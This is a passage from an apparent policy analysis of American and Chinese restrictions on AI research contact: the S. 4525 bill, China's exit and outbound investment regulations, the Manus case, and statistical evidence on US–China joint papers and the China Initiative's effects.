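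The bill's reach would depend heavily on the word "associated", which it does not define. The word might cover only current employees, or it might include visiting professors and recent graduates. The White House science office would have to settle this in guidance for all agencies. An agency head could grant a waiver if national security required it, or if the collaboration were essential to a clearly defined scientific, public health or security purpose that nobody could reasonably achieve otherwise. The agency would then have 30 days to give Congress the recipient's name and the reasons for the waiver. The bill has no general exemption for work on AI safety.

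The bill has made little progress on its own. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction on 14 May. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee and sponsors the House version, also submitted its text as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill, according to *House Moves National Defense Administration Act Forward* from NAICU, an association of private colleges. In October he was still urging Congress to pass the research bill.

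He had proposed a similar restriction in 2025, the SAFE Research Act. Whereas S. 4525 restricts how researchers may spend an award, the SAFE Research Act would have denied awards to researchers if they or their collaborators were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, 2025). The House included it in its defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text, according to Duke University's *NDAA Text Released, Vote Expected Wednesday*.

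Congress had still not finished the 2027 defence bill by mid-November 2026. The House had passed its version in July by 216 to 212. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version, and staff from the two chambers were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate version would write the Pentagon's research security programme into law and extend the funding limit again, judging by the section titles listed on Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracking site. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, including S. 4525, expires when the new Congress meets. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the push for restrictions may continue. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told a Select Committee hearing that the Chinese army must not be able to weaponise American breakthroughs in fields such as "sensitive AI", as quoted in GovCIO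 Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

### The security case and its critics

Supporters of these measures argue first that the government should not pay for research with organisations it has listed as threats. Moolenaar and Banks make this case in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Unveils Legislation to Protect Taxpayer Funded Research From China* (2026), warning that dual-use technology could strengthen the Chinese military. The argument doesn't require proof of theft, but it does depend on the quality of the lists, which the government sometimes gets wrong or fails to defend. The Pentagon removed the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec from its list of military companies after a court granted a preliminary injunction in August 2026, though it may list the company again.

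They also point to the scale of the contact. AMAC recounts that a 2025 congressional investigation found about 1,400 papers over two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese entities, more than half of them with organisations in China's defence research and industrial base. The Pentagon was therefore paying for work with institutions it had reason to avoid, but the number of papers doesn't measure what China gained, because anyone can read a published paper. The gain would have come from what the co-authors taught each other while working together, which is the kind of help Collins's laser builders needed. Much of the security case against contact therefore rests on the same tacit knowledge that makes contact useful for safety.

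Critics reply that the programmes have caught few spies in universities. Lee and Li cite an earlier study of Economic Espionage Act cases, which found that only 3 per cent involved possible trade secret theft from academic institutions and that people of Asian heritage were twice as likely as others to be falsely accused. The disparity in false accusations is a serious objection to how prosecutors chose their cases. The 3 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because academics publish most of what they know and hold few trade secrets, so the share could be low even if a lot of unwritten know-how was transferred.

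Universities object more to blanket bans than to screening. The AAU and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities opposed the SAFE Research Act in a letter that AIP quotes. They preferred the Pentagon's project-by-project review because it allows collaborations that reveal where China and others are "already leapfrogging the United States". They also pointed out that agencies were losing many of their research security staff. Having fewer staff would make careful review harder, but it would also make S. 4525's waivers harder to obtain.

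The case for screening individual projects is particularly good in AI safety. A joint paper on testing whether a model deceives its users may pose little military risk, while one on guiding drones may pose a great deal, but restrictions based on a list of institutions treat both alike. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for example, helped convene a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety in March 2024, a year before the United States added it to the Entity List. Under S. 4525, an American who wanted to use a federal grant for a safety paper with its staff would need a waiver.

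## Chinese restrictions on researchers' travel

American measures mainly limit whom researchers may work with and who may enter the United States. China also limits which of its own citizens may leave. Two public Chinese regulations took effect in 2026. One lets officials stop people who have broken technology export rules from going abroad, and the other treats sending technical staff abroad as a possible technology export. According to press reports based on unnamed sources, leading AI staff must also get official approval for every foreign trip. This broader restriction concerns AI researchers most, but neither regulation contains it.

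### What the press has reported

The earliest reports date from March 2025. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had begun warning leading AI entrepreneurs against travel to the United States. The authorities feared that researchers might leak technical information, that American companies might acquire valuable intellectual property, or that the United States might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The last fear has a precedent in the case of Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, whom Canada arrested in December 2018 at the request of the United States and who could not return to China until September 2021.

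That same month, staff at DeepSeek reportedly began handing their passports to the company, shortly after its R1 model had drawn worldwide attention. The reason given was that their work might give them access to state or commercial secrets. It was unclear how far this was the company's own policy and how far the government had asked for it. DeepSeek is a private company, but Chinese public employers have long held staff passports. In February 2025, the campaign group Human Rights Watch described how the practice had spread from senior officials to ordinary staff at schools, universities and hospitals, who need approval to get their passports back.

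On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing "advanced AI work" of strategic importance at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek were formally required to get approval from the "relevant authorities" before going abroad. According to Nusca's summary of the report, *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), the requirement applied to founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority or by role. The Next Web, covering the same report, adds that researchers at other companies surrendered their passports. Nusca and The Decoder mention only the approval requirement, so the evidence for passport collection beyond DeepSeek is weaker.

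Bloomberg's second report, in late September, said China had extended the approval requirement to spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, and that officials planned to add more people over time. The Business Times republished it as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Bloomberg's sources described an approval requirement, not an outright ban, and did not know whether it covers the families of everyone already on the list. The industry ministry did not respond to a request for comment.

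Dozens of news outlets have repeated these claims, but they rely almost entirely on Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal, so their coverage adds little confirmation. The two Bloomberg reports are consistent with each other, and the restrictions they describe resemble controls that China already applies to nuclear scientists, executives of state companies and prominent university researchers. The approval requirement is therefore plausible, although its exact terms remain uncertain.

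### The exit rules

China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already allowed the authorities to stop citizens who "may endanger national security or interests" from leaving. On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation that sets out more specific grounds. It is Order No. 841, and it took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text released by the state news agency Xinhua alongside an English translation. Article 4 has three grounds for an exit ban:

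| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
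| Breaking export control, technology trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No term given |

The third ground is the relevant one for AI researchers. In a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) stress that it requires a violation, so officials may not use it against someone merely because of their job or employer. They add that the order creates no new general system of exit approval. CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises companies on trade controls, reads the ground more broadly, as a clear legal basis for exit bans on people who may threaten national security even if they have broken no export rule. The wording supports Song and Guan, because it applies to a citizen who "violates" regulations. But their reading gives researchers limited protection,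 since the older law lets officials act on a broader security ground.

Article 6 requires officials to tell the person in writing why they have imposed a ban and how to challenge it. They may withhold this notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In that case, a researcher might learn of the ban only at the airport. Article 3 allows immigration officers to question travellers about their reasons for a trip and to demand documents or electronic data. It also makes anyone who issues an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy.

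Employers may restrict travel further to avoid a violation. Song and Guan advise technology companies to check what information staff will share abroad, including in conversation, and to set written limits before core technical staff leave. They also recommend a review before former employees join research projects overseas. Under such a policy, a researcher should have little difficulty presenting a published paper, but might not be free to explain informally why a training method failed. Collins found that laser builders depended on this kind of unwritten detail.

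### The outbound investment rules

State Council Order No. 837, published on 1 June 2026 and in force since 1 July, mainly regulates companies' investment abroad. It has 34 articles, and its stated aims are to promote investment and protect national security, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026). Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) explains that Beijing had previously regulated such investment through separate rules from several agencies.

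*Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, quotes in English a clause that applies to technical staff. The clause names four activities in connection with prohibited exports: sending technical personnel across borders, organising people to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad. Morrison Foerster reads this as confirming that export restrictions cover technology that moves with people, as well as through licences and sales of intellectual property.

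Under the clause, a company can send an engineer abroad but cannot use the engineer to transfer technology that it could not lawfully export. The American deemed-export rule works in much the same way.

How much AI work the two orders affect depends on which technologies China controls. The October 2026 proposal to control 23 AI technologies would forbid exports of six and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. If the government adopts it, more AI staff could break a technology export rule and face an exit ban. The proposal would exclude public-domain research and provide automatic licences for some cross-border joint research, which could allow work on safety. The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the scope of the controls as still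 unsettled. Exporters must already register the listed technologies, and those that don't may be breaking the rules even before the list is final.

### The Manus case

The best-documented exit ban in the AI industry concerns a company sale. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, launched Manus in March 2025. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports with little supervision. That summer the start-up became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), a South China Morning Post article. On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying the company for about $2 billion, according to Reuters.

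In March 2026, the Chinese authorities barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to press reports cited by CISTEC. Nusca reports that the ban covered the co-founders. On 27 April, China's economic planning agency announced that the office reviewing foreign investment for security risks had prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* gives the date and the deciding office but does not mention the exit ban.

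Meta had already begun to absorb the start-up. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). Manus announced on 1 September that it was independent again. It then raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent (UA.News, *Manus raises over $500 million after Meta deal was scrapped*), and began hiring a team to build products for China. It is unclear whether the founders can now travel freely.

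The reported ban came four months before the State Council published the exit rules, so officials did not need the rules' new technology ground to impose it. Moving the company to Singapore did not protect the founders. Chinese researchers who work abroad might reasonably worry about visiting home if their employer gets into a dispute with Beijing. But the Manus case is weak evidence about ordinary scientific travel. The authorities were trying to stop an American company from acquiring a whole business and its technology, so they had an obvious reason to keep the founders in China while they reviewed the deal. They have no comparable reason to stop a doctoral student from going to a conference.

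### Beijing's reasons and its critics

Officials publicly explained the exit rules in a question-and-answer text, which the trading platform Webull reposted in machine translation. They said some citizens had illegally transferred technology after going abroad and had endangered the country's industrial and technological security. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), the official summary for foreign readers, omits this reason and mentions only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

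The reasons given for the approval requirement come from unnamed sources and the journalists who spoke to them. Bloomberg reported that officials became more worried about losing people and technology after Meta bought Manus, but said the travel limits do not necessarily result from that case. The worry has some basis, because an engineer who joins an American competitor brings tacit knowledge along. The American security case against joint research rests largely on the same concern.

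Before the AI restrictions of 2026, Human Rights Watch criticised Chinese law for letting officials restrict travel on vague claims of national security. Its report was about citizens who could not get passports, including many Tibetans and Uyghurs. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has signed, recognises everyone's freedom to leave any country. A government may limit that freedom for national security, but the limit must have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and restrict travel no more than needed. Human Rights Watch also says the government should explain how a particular person's departure would threaten security.

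By this standard, the reported approval requirement looks worse than the published exit rules. Order No. 841 at least requires a violation and normally a written explanation. An unpublished list with no known criteria gives people no way to tell whether it covers them or how to get off it. The published rules are still open to abuse. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP that they give China a "wide remit" and that outsiders will only learn from actual cases how officials use it (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

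The restrictions may also drive away some of the people China most wants to keep. Nusca notes that Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, argues that incentives keep talented people at home better than coercion does. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Those who leave might still exchange ideas with colleagues in China, but if they returned to teach them in person, they might not be allowed to leave again.

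### How many researchers the restrictions affect

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people need approval. The Next Web says the number is growing towards several thousand researchers but gives no source. Bloomberg's sources mentioned only "several people" whom officials had notified about family travel. A list of a few dozen founders and chief scientists would have very different consequences from one that covered whole research departments. Even a short list could affect safety practice, though, if it included the people who decide whether a company delays a model.

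It is also unclear how far the new requirement applies to universities. Some academics already needed permission under older rules, but the 2026 reports concern private companies. They do not indicate whether safety researchers are on the list or whether officials treat safety work more leniently. Officials could consider a company's safety staff just as sensitive as its other engineers, since both may know its most advanced models equally well.

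How often officials refuse permission and how long approval takes are also unknown. If they approve nearly every trip within a few days, the requirement is mostly a nuisance and would barely change k in the diffusion model. If approval takes months, a researcher could miss a conference without ever receiving a refusal, and k could fall considerably for the companies involved. Attendance at conferences and safety dialogues might provide indirect evidence, but Chinese researchers may also stay away because they cannot get a visa or because Chinese scientific societies are boycotting an event. Even complete figures on refusals would omit people who decided not to apply.

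## Counts of joint papers and citations

If the restrictions are reducing contact between American and Chinese researchers, the two groups should be writing fewer papers together. Joint papers are easy to count because authors list their institutions. The published results differ, but most are compatible because the researchers measured different things in different collections of papers. Across all the sciences, the Quincy Institute puts the peak in US–China papers in 2017, whereas Japanese government analysts found no fall until 2021, according to ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. In AI, some researchers find that joint work kept growing, and others that the two countries have been drifting apart since the 2000s.

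### Three ways to measure collaboration

A researcher can count joint papers, divide that count by a larger total, or compare it with the number expected by chance. The invented example below shows how the three measures can move in different directions. It assumes that every international paper has authors from exactly two countries.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| International papers worldwide | 2,000 | 6,000 |
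| Country A's international papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Country B's international papers | 400 | 2,400 |
| Papers by A and B together | 90 | 240 |
| Joint papers as a share of A's | 9% | 12% |
| Joint papers as a share of B's | 22.5% | 10% |
| Joint papers expected by chance | 100 | 400 |

The number of joint papers has more than doubled. Their share of A's international work has risen, but their share of B's has fallen by more than half because B has grown quickly and found other partners. The last row shows how many papers A and B would write together if researchers chose foreign partners at random. This is roughly A's total times B's total, divided by twice the worldwide total. For Year 1 that gives 1,000 × 400 / 4,000, or 100 papers, which is close to the actual number. By Year 2 the actual number was far below the number expected by chance.

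The share of China's papers that have an American co-author is the most useful of these figures for the convergence argument, because k in the diffusion model depends on how much contact a typical Chinese developer has with people who already use a practice. If joint papers double while the number of Chinese researchers quadruples, a typical Chinese researcher has less contact than before. The comparison with chance shows whether researchers in two countries work together more or less than the countries' sizes would predict, but not whether they have enough contact for a practice to spread.

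### Rising numbers and falling shares

The US and China produced more than 46,000 joint AI papers in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses ETO's data. Digital Science, a research technology company, analyzed a different database, Dimensions, for 2000 to 2024 and also found that China was the strongest partner of American AI researchers, as Ellis (2025) reports in *New report shows China dominates in AI research*.

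Growth in joint AI papers had nearly stopped by 2021, however. ETO found that they rose by about 3 per cent that year, while the Japanese analysts found that US–China papers in all fields had started to decline, falling by 5 per cent. ETO warns that the two datasets may not match exactly. Stanford University's 2023 *AI Index Report* gives a similar increase for AI of 2.1 per cent, the smallest yearly rise since 2010.

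Data for later years point to a decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 in the Web of Science, a large citation database. They found that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and that the share of joint publications has fallen in recent years. They divide the period into a network led by Western countries until 2009, China's rise from 2010 to 2016, peak collaboration under political strain from 2017 to 2021, and "strategic bifurcation" from 2022. In an interview with The Wire China in April 2026, the lead author, Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, described two emerging clusters, one centred on China and the other on the United States. Such clusters can form while many links between them remain, so "bifurcation" does not mean that collaboration has ended.

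The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a security think tank, also found a peak in 2019. Its *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* draws on more than 7 million papers from 2005 to 2024, but AI is only part of the 74 technologies they cover. ASPI also took its papers from the Web of Science, so the matching date is weaker confirmation than it would be from a separate database.

ASPI gives a joint paper less weight when authors from other countries also took part. It then adjusts for the growth of research by calculating a "collaboration intensity":

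I(A,B) = C(A,B) / √(R(A) × R(B))

Here C(A,B) is the weighted number of joint papers, and R(A) and R(B) are the two countries' total research outputs. On this measure, US–China collaboration is returning to its 2005 level. The share of China's international collaborations that involve American scientists has fallen from nearly half in 2016 to slightly more than a quarter. The United States is still China's largest partner. Part of the drop comes from China's growing ties with countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which can reduce the American share even if no American stops working with a Chinese colleague.

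The level of US–China collaboration also varies between branches of AI. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and mid-2024. In 2020–2024, US–China work made up about 12.4 per cent of international collaboration at these conferences, the largest share for any pair of countries. The share was about 15 per cent in web research and information retrieval but only about 8 per cent in machine learning, where the United States collaborated less with China than with Britain or Germany.

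This may be important for safety practice because the machine learning group consists of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where researchers present much of the work behind today's large models. Li and colleagues' data also show a sharp fall in all international collaboration in machine learning after 2020. The team suspects this is related to US–China relations, but the data do not test that explanation.

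Gaps in the records could also explain some of the fall. The share of machine learning papers written with industry dropped steeply at the same time, to 11.4 per cent, as it would if the database had lost many authors' affiliations. The list of the fastest-cited machine learning papers gives no institution for one of its five entries, and it gives 2017 as the date of two famous NeurIPS papers from 2012 and 2014. Missing affiliations would lower both the international and industry rates. They would not so easily explain why China ranks lower among America's partners in machine learning than in other branches, unless Chinese affiliations were missing more often than British or German ones.

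### Ties compared with chance

*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares US–China ties with the level expected by chance, using about 2 million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and listed in the open database OpenAlex. Since 2008, the US and China have written more AI papers together than any other pair of countries. The number of these joint papers has risen steadily since the 1990s, but the number expected by chance is higher and has risen faster.

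China's growth explains much of the rise in the expected number. According to *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), the American share of the world's AI papers fell from 27.6 per cent in 2000 to 12.0 per cent in 2025, while the Chinese share rose from 4.9 to 35.9 per cent. If authors paired up at random worldwide, the probability that a pair had one member in each country would be twice the product of these shares, or 2.7 per cent in 2000 and 8.6 per cent in 2025. Under random pairing, the proportion of US–China pairs would therefore have more than tripled, even though the American share of papers more than halved.

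Gallo's team used a more careful null model. For each year, they recorded how many joint papers every country had and with how many other countries. A computer then generated 500 random networks that preserved both totals on average and left everything else to chance. The average number of US–China papers across these networks is the expected number. The team expressed the gap between the real and expected numbers as a z-score:

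z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number of joint papers varies from one random network to another. Suppose that in the invented example it is 10 in Year 1 and 20 in Year 2. The z-score for A and B then falls from (90 − 100)/10, or −1, to (240 − 400)/20, or −8, even though they write far more papers together. The team calls a tie significant if its z-score averages more than 2, meaning that the countries work together much more than chance would predict. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but the two had no significant tie with each other.

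A z-score can fall even when the percentage shortfall has not grown. If A and B had written 90 per cent of the expected papers in both years, z would still have dropped from −1 to −2, because a 10 per cent shortfall is less likely to arise by chance when the numbers are larger. The team's main null model mostly avoids this problem. Its formula makes the standard deviation for a strong tie about as large as the expected number, so z depends mainly on the ratio of observed to expected papers. But z for such a tie can hardly go below −1, even if the two countries stop working together completely.

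The researchers repeated the analysis with a statistical correction for this wide variation, and again with a method that swaps links between countries while keeping each country's total fixed. The United States and China moved apart in all three versions. The raw figures also show the gap between expected and observed papers widening.

Gallo and his colleagues found the same pattern in citations. The two countries cite each other more than they used to, but less than the overall volume of their foreign citations would predict, and the shortfall has grown. This shortfall is not good evidence that p, the spread of practices through papers, has fallen. A Chinese group needs to read about a safety test only once to try it, and the absolute number of citations suggests that researchers in each country still read plenty of the other's papers.

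The comparison with chance also explains how ASPI's results fit with Gallo's. ASPI's intensity must have risen above its 2005 level before drifting back, whereas Gallo's z-scores fell throughout. If researchers chose partners at random, ASPI's intensity would tend to rise with the geometric mean of the two countries' shares of world research, which rose in AI as China grew. American and Chinese researchers could therefore collaborate more intensively by ASPI's measure even as their collaboration fell further below the level expected by chance.

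It is harder to say how much of the divergence is political. Distance and language probably reduce US–China collaboration, but they also did so in 2000, so they explain a low level better than a decline. A more serious difficulty in attributing the divergence to politics is that most of the largest producers of AI research are diverging from one another by this measure. Britain, Germany, France and Italy have significant ties with less productive neighbours but not with each other, and few people would attribute that to security policy. Some of the US–China divergence may therefore reflect how large research systems develop, or how the null model treats them. But size can't fully explain it, because Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States over the same period.

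### What the timing shows

The divergence Gallo found began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, so the restrictions since 2018 cannot be its only cause. More collaboration inside China would not by itself create the shortfall, because the null model starts from papers that already have a foreign co-author. China's new foreign partnerships must therefore have gone disproportionately to countries other than the United States. ASPI's data on Pakistan and Saudi Arabia fit this explanation, though they are not limited to AI.

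The restrictions could still have made matters worse after 2018. ASPI argues that they did, because the downturn coincided with the launch of American research security policies, particularly the China Initiative. But the pandemic, which closed borders early in 2020, could also explain a peak in 2019. The Japanese analysts found that international papers in general rose by 7 per cent in 2021 while US–China papers fell, which suggests a problem specific to these two countries. This does not rule out the pandemic as the cause, because China kept its borders closed for longer than most countries. Counts of papers can show when a change happened, but comparing researchers affected by a policy with similar researchers who were not is a better way to find the cause.

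Gallo's collaboration data end in 2021, three years after the China Initiative began, so they predate the chip controls of October 2022, the Pentagon's funding limits and China's reported travel approvals. They are good evidence of a long-term trend but weak evidence of how quickly the shared base has shrunk since 2021. The available counts for that later period are Zhang's, which run to 2025, ASPI's, which run to 2024, and a simple count from a single conference.

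### Joint papers at NeurIPS

The technology magazine WIRED counted papers at NeurIPS with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. It found 134 among 4,497 papers in 2024 and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. Joint papers rose by 5 per cent and total papers by 18 per cent, so the joint share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent.

A two-proportion test shows whether a fall of this size could easily be chance. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the total numbers of papers, and p the share in both years combined, which is 275 out of 9,787, or 2.8 per cent. The test statistic is

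z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

The difference between the shares is 0.31 percentage points and its standard error is 0.34 points, so z is about 0.9. If the underlying share had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about a third of the time. Researchers conventionally look for a z of about 2, which would have required the number of joint papers to fall to about 123.

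WIRED counted every accepted paper rather than a sample, but chance still affects the count because reviewers make close decisions. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to KrASIA, and slightly different decisions could have changed the number of joint papers by a dozen or more. The data are consistent with a fall of about a third in the share of joint papers between 2024 and 2025, or a rise of about a tenth. They rule out a collapse but not a steady decline, which would take several more years of data to detect.

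### What the counts miss

Counts of joint papers lag behind changes in contact between researchers. NeurIPS takes submissions in May and meets in December, so the papers of December 2025 mostly report work from 2024 and early 2025. Their authors finished them before the Pentagon tightened its guidance in March 2026 and before Bloomberg reported China's approval requirement that May. Journals usually take longer to publish than conferences. Researchers who already know each other can keep writing together for years without meeting, so the number of joint papers may not fall much even after new contacts have become rare.

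Double affiliations can distort the counts in either direction. A professor with posts in Boston and Beijing can make a paper look like a US–China collaboration even if the whole team works in one laboratory. American investigators have paid particular attention to such second posts since 2018, and if the professor gives up the Beijing post or leaves it off the paper, the count falls even though nobody has stopped working together. A paper by Microsoft staff in Beijing and Seattle also counts as joint, though they work for the same company. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) note in *From Beijing to San Francisco* that a growing number of NeurIPS authors are affiliated with both a university and a company, but the two need not be in different countries.

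Gallo and Li both list Hong Kong separately from mainland China, so they do not count a paper by authors in Hong Kong and California as US–China work. A study that included Hong Kong in China would find more joint papers.

These ambiguities may help explain why some researchers see less collaboration than the counts suggest. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he had observed "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries. ETO's total works out to about 4,600 joint AI papers a year. Ren's impression could reflect conditions in his own part of the field, or how few new projects are starting.

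The largest gap in these counts concerns companies. Li's team suggests that companies with large computing resources increasingly do machine learning research internally and collaborate less with universities. The counts omit work that companies never publish and conversations between their engineers and people elsewhere. They are therefore least informative about the developers of the most powerful models, on whom safety practice depends. They also do not separate safety research from other AI research.

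### Do joint papers do better because of the collaboration?

Supporters of cooperation often point out that joint papers by American and Chinese researchers attract more attention than papers from either country alone. The best evidence in AI comes from *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024), which analyses 5.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2021 in the Microsoft Academic Graph, another large database. Gallo found fewer than half as many over a longer period, which shows how much the definition of an AI paper can vary.

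The researchers assigned each paper to the country of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory. Joint US–Chinese papers tend to have more authors, and Chinese laboratory heads who work with Americans are more likely to be at a top institution. The researchers therefore compared papers only with others from the same year, with the same team size and last-author institution. They measured impact by citations in the first two years.

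Throughout the period, Chinese-led papers with American co-authors received more citations than matched papers without them. For American-led papers, having Chinese co-authors made no difference in the first decade but gave a clear advantage in the last five years. The advantage was larger in AI than in seven other branches of computer science.

Strong researchers may simply be more likely to find partners abroad. The team tried to account for this by comparing papers with the same last author, and still found an advantage. This comparison controls for differences between laboratory heads but not between projects. A professor may offer the most promising project to a foreign partner, or a foreign partner may agree to join only that one. The co-author may also be an exceptional researcher who would have improved the paper from any country.

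Joint papers may also get more citations because more people hear about them. If a paper has authors in Pittsburgh and Shanghai, their colleagues in both countries are likely to notice it. The team tried to exclude this effect by ignoring citations from the paper's own country, but for an American-led paper that still leaves citations from China, where the Chinese co-author is best known.

Joint papers were also more likely to appear at five leading AI conferences, whose reviewers are not supposed to see the authors' names. This suggests that reputation does not explain everything. But the comparison used overall rates instead of matched papers, so stronger groups may be more likely to collaborate. Collaboration probably has some benefit, but the evidence does not show how large it is.

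The distinction matters less for the spread of safety practice than for research policy. If strong researchers are more likely to collaborate, joint papers connect people whom others in their own countries imitate. Losing those ties could then do more damage than you would expect from their small number.

AlShebli and her colleagues also show how much joint work depends on scientists who have moved between the two countries. Among AI scientists in China, those who had previously worked in the United States wrote 54 per cent of their later papers with American-based co-authors, compared with 3 per cent for similar scientists who had not. For scientists in the United States, the figures were 42 per cent for those who had moved from China and 1.5 per cent for the others. The scientists who moved may already have been keener to collaborate, so moving probably does not explain the whole difference.

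Among scientists who moved to China, the share of papers with US-based co-authors fell from 57 per cent just after the move to about 36 per cent a decade later. Among those who moved to the United States, the share with China-based co-authors rose from 45 to 51 per cent. If fewer young researchers can now move in either direction, the number of joint papers could keep falling for a decade after the restrictions that caused the decline.

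## Natural experiments on the American investigations

The China Initiative and the NIH inquiries put some scientists under much more pressure than others. Economists can treat this as a natural experiment, in which an event they don't control affects one group and largely spares a similar one. If the two groups followed similar trends before the event and diverged afterward, the event is the likely cause of the difference.

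### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In this invented example, the affected group is American scientists with Chinese co-authors, and the comparison group is American scientists whose foreign co-authors all come from other countries.

| Papers per scientist per year | Before | After | Change |
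|---|---|---|---|
| With Chinese co-authors | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| With other foreign co-authors | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.5 |

The affected scientists wrote more papers than before, but their gain was only half the comparison group's. If they had kept pace, they would have reached 6 papers a year, so they lost half a paper a year, or about 8 per cent. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this loss.

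The groups need not start at the same level, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount if nothing had happened. Nobody can observe this, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years. The estimated loss also depends on whether the groups are assumed to change by an equal amount or an equal percentage. The comparison group grew by 25 per cent, and the same percentage growth would have taken the affected scientists to 6.25 papers, making their loss 0.75 papers.

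The estimate is also wrong if the event affected the comparison group. If fear of investigation reduced that group's output by 0.2 papers a year, the affected group lost 0.7 papers a year rather than the estimated 0.5. If the comparison group instead won grants that the affected scientists had lost, 0.5 is too high.

### Students, citations and output up to 2019

Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, made several such comparisons across science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They traced careers through CVs that academics post on the website ORCID, and inferred ethnicity from names. They date the start of the tensions to 2016, two years before the China Initiative, when Donald Trump was campaigning on hostility to China. Their estimates therefore reflect the general worsening of relations as well as the investigations. The margins of error below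 are at the 95 per cent level, based on the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Affected group | Comparison group | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a doctorate in the United States | Students with Chinese names | Other students | −3.5 points (±1.5), or 15% |
| Taking a first job in the United States after an American degree | Graduates with Chinese names | Other graduates | −3.6 points (±1.9), or 4% |
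| Share of references in Chinese papers | References to American papers | References to British papers | −1.4 points (±0.9), or 6.5% |
| Share of references that go to Chinese papers | American papers | British papers | No significant change |
| Yearly papers by scientists in the United States | Scientists with Chinese names | Similar scientists with other names | −2.0% (±1.4) |
| Yearly papers by scientists in China | Those who mainly cited American work | Those who mainly cited British work | −2.4% (±3.1) |

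The fall in doctoral entry is the most important of these results for the shared base. Chinese students became more likely to enrol in other English-speaking countries but no more likely to enrol in China, so better Chinese universities do not seem to explain the fall. The fall was larger, at 5.8 points, among students whose earlier degree came from a top-ranked university. Flynn and colleagues estimate that about 5,760 fewer Chinese students started American doctorates between 2016 and 2019 than otherwise would have.

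American departments have a limited number of places, so other students may have taken the places Chinese students left. This would raise the comparison group's rate and exaggerate the gap. About 16 per cent of students in the data had Chinese names, so if other students filled every vacated place, the true fall would be about 2.9 points instead of 3.5, which is still substantial. The team also checked whether Indian students had crowded out Chinese ones, and found no rise in the Indian share after 2016.

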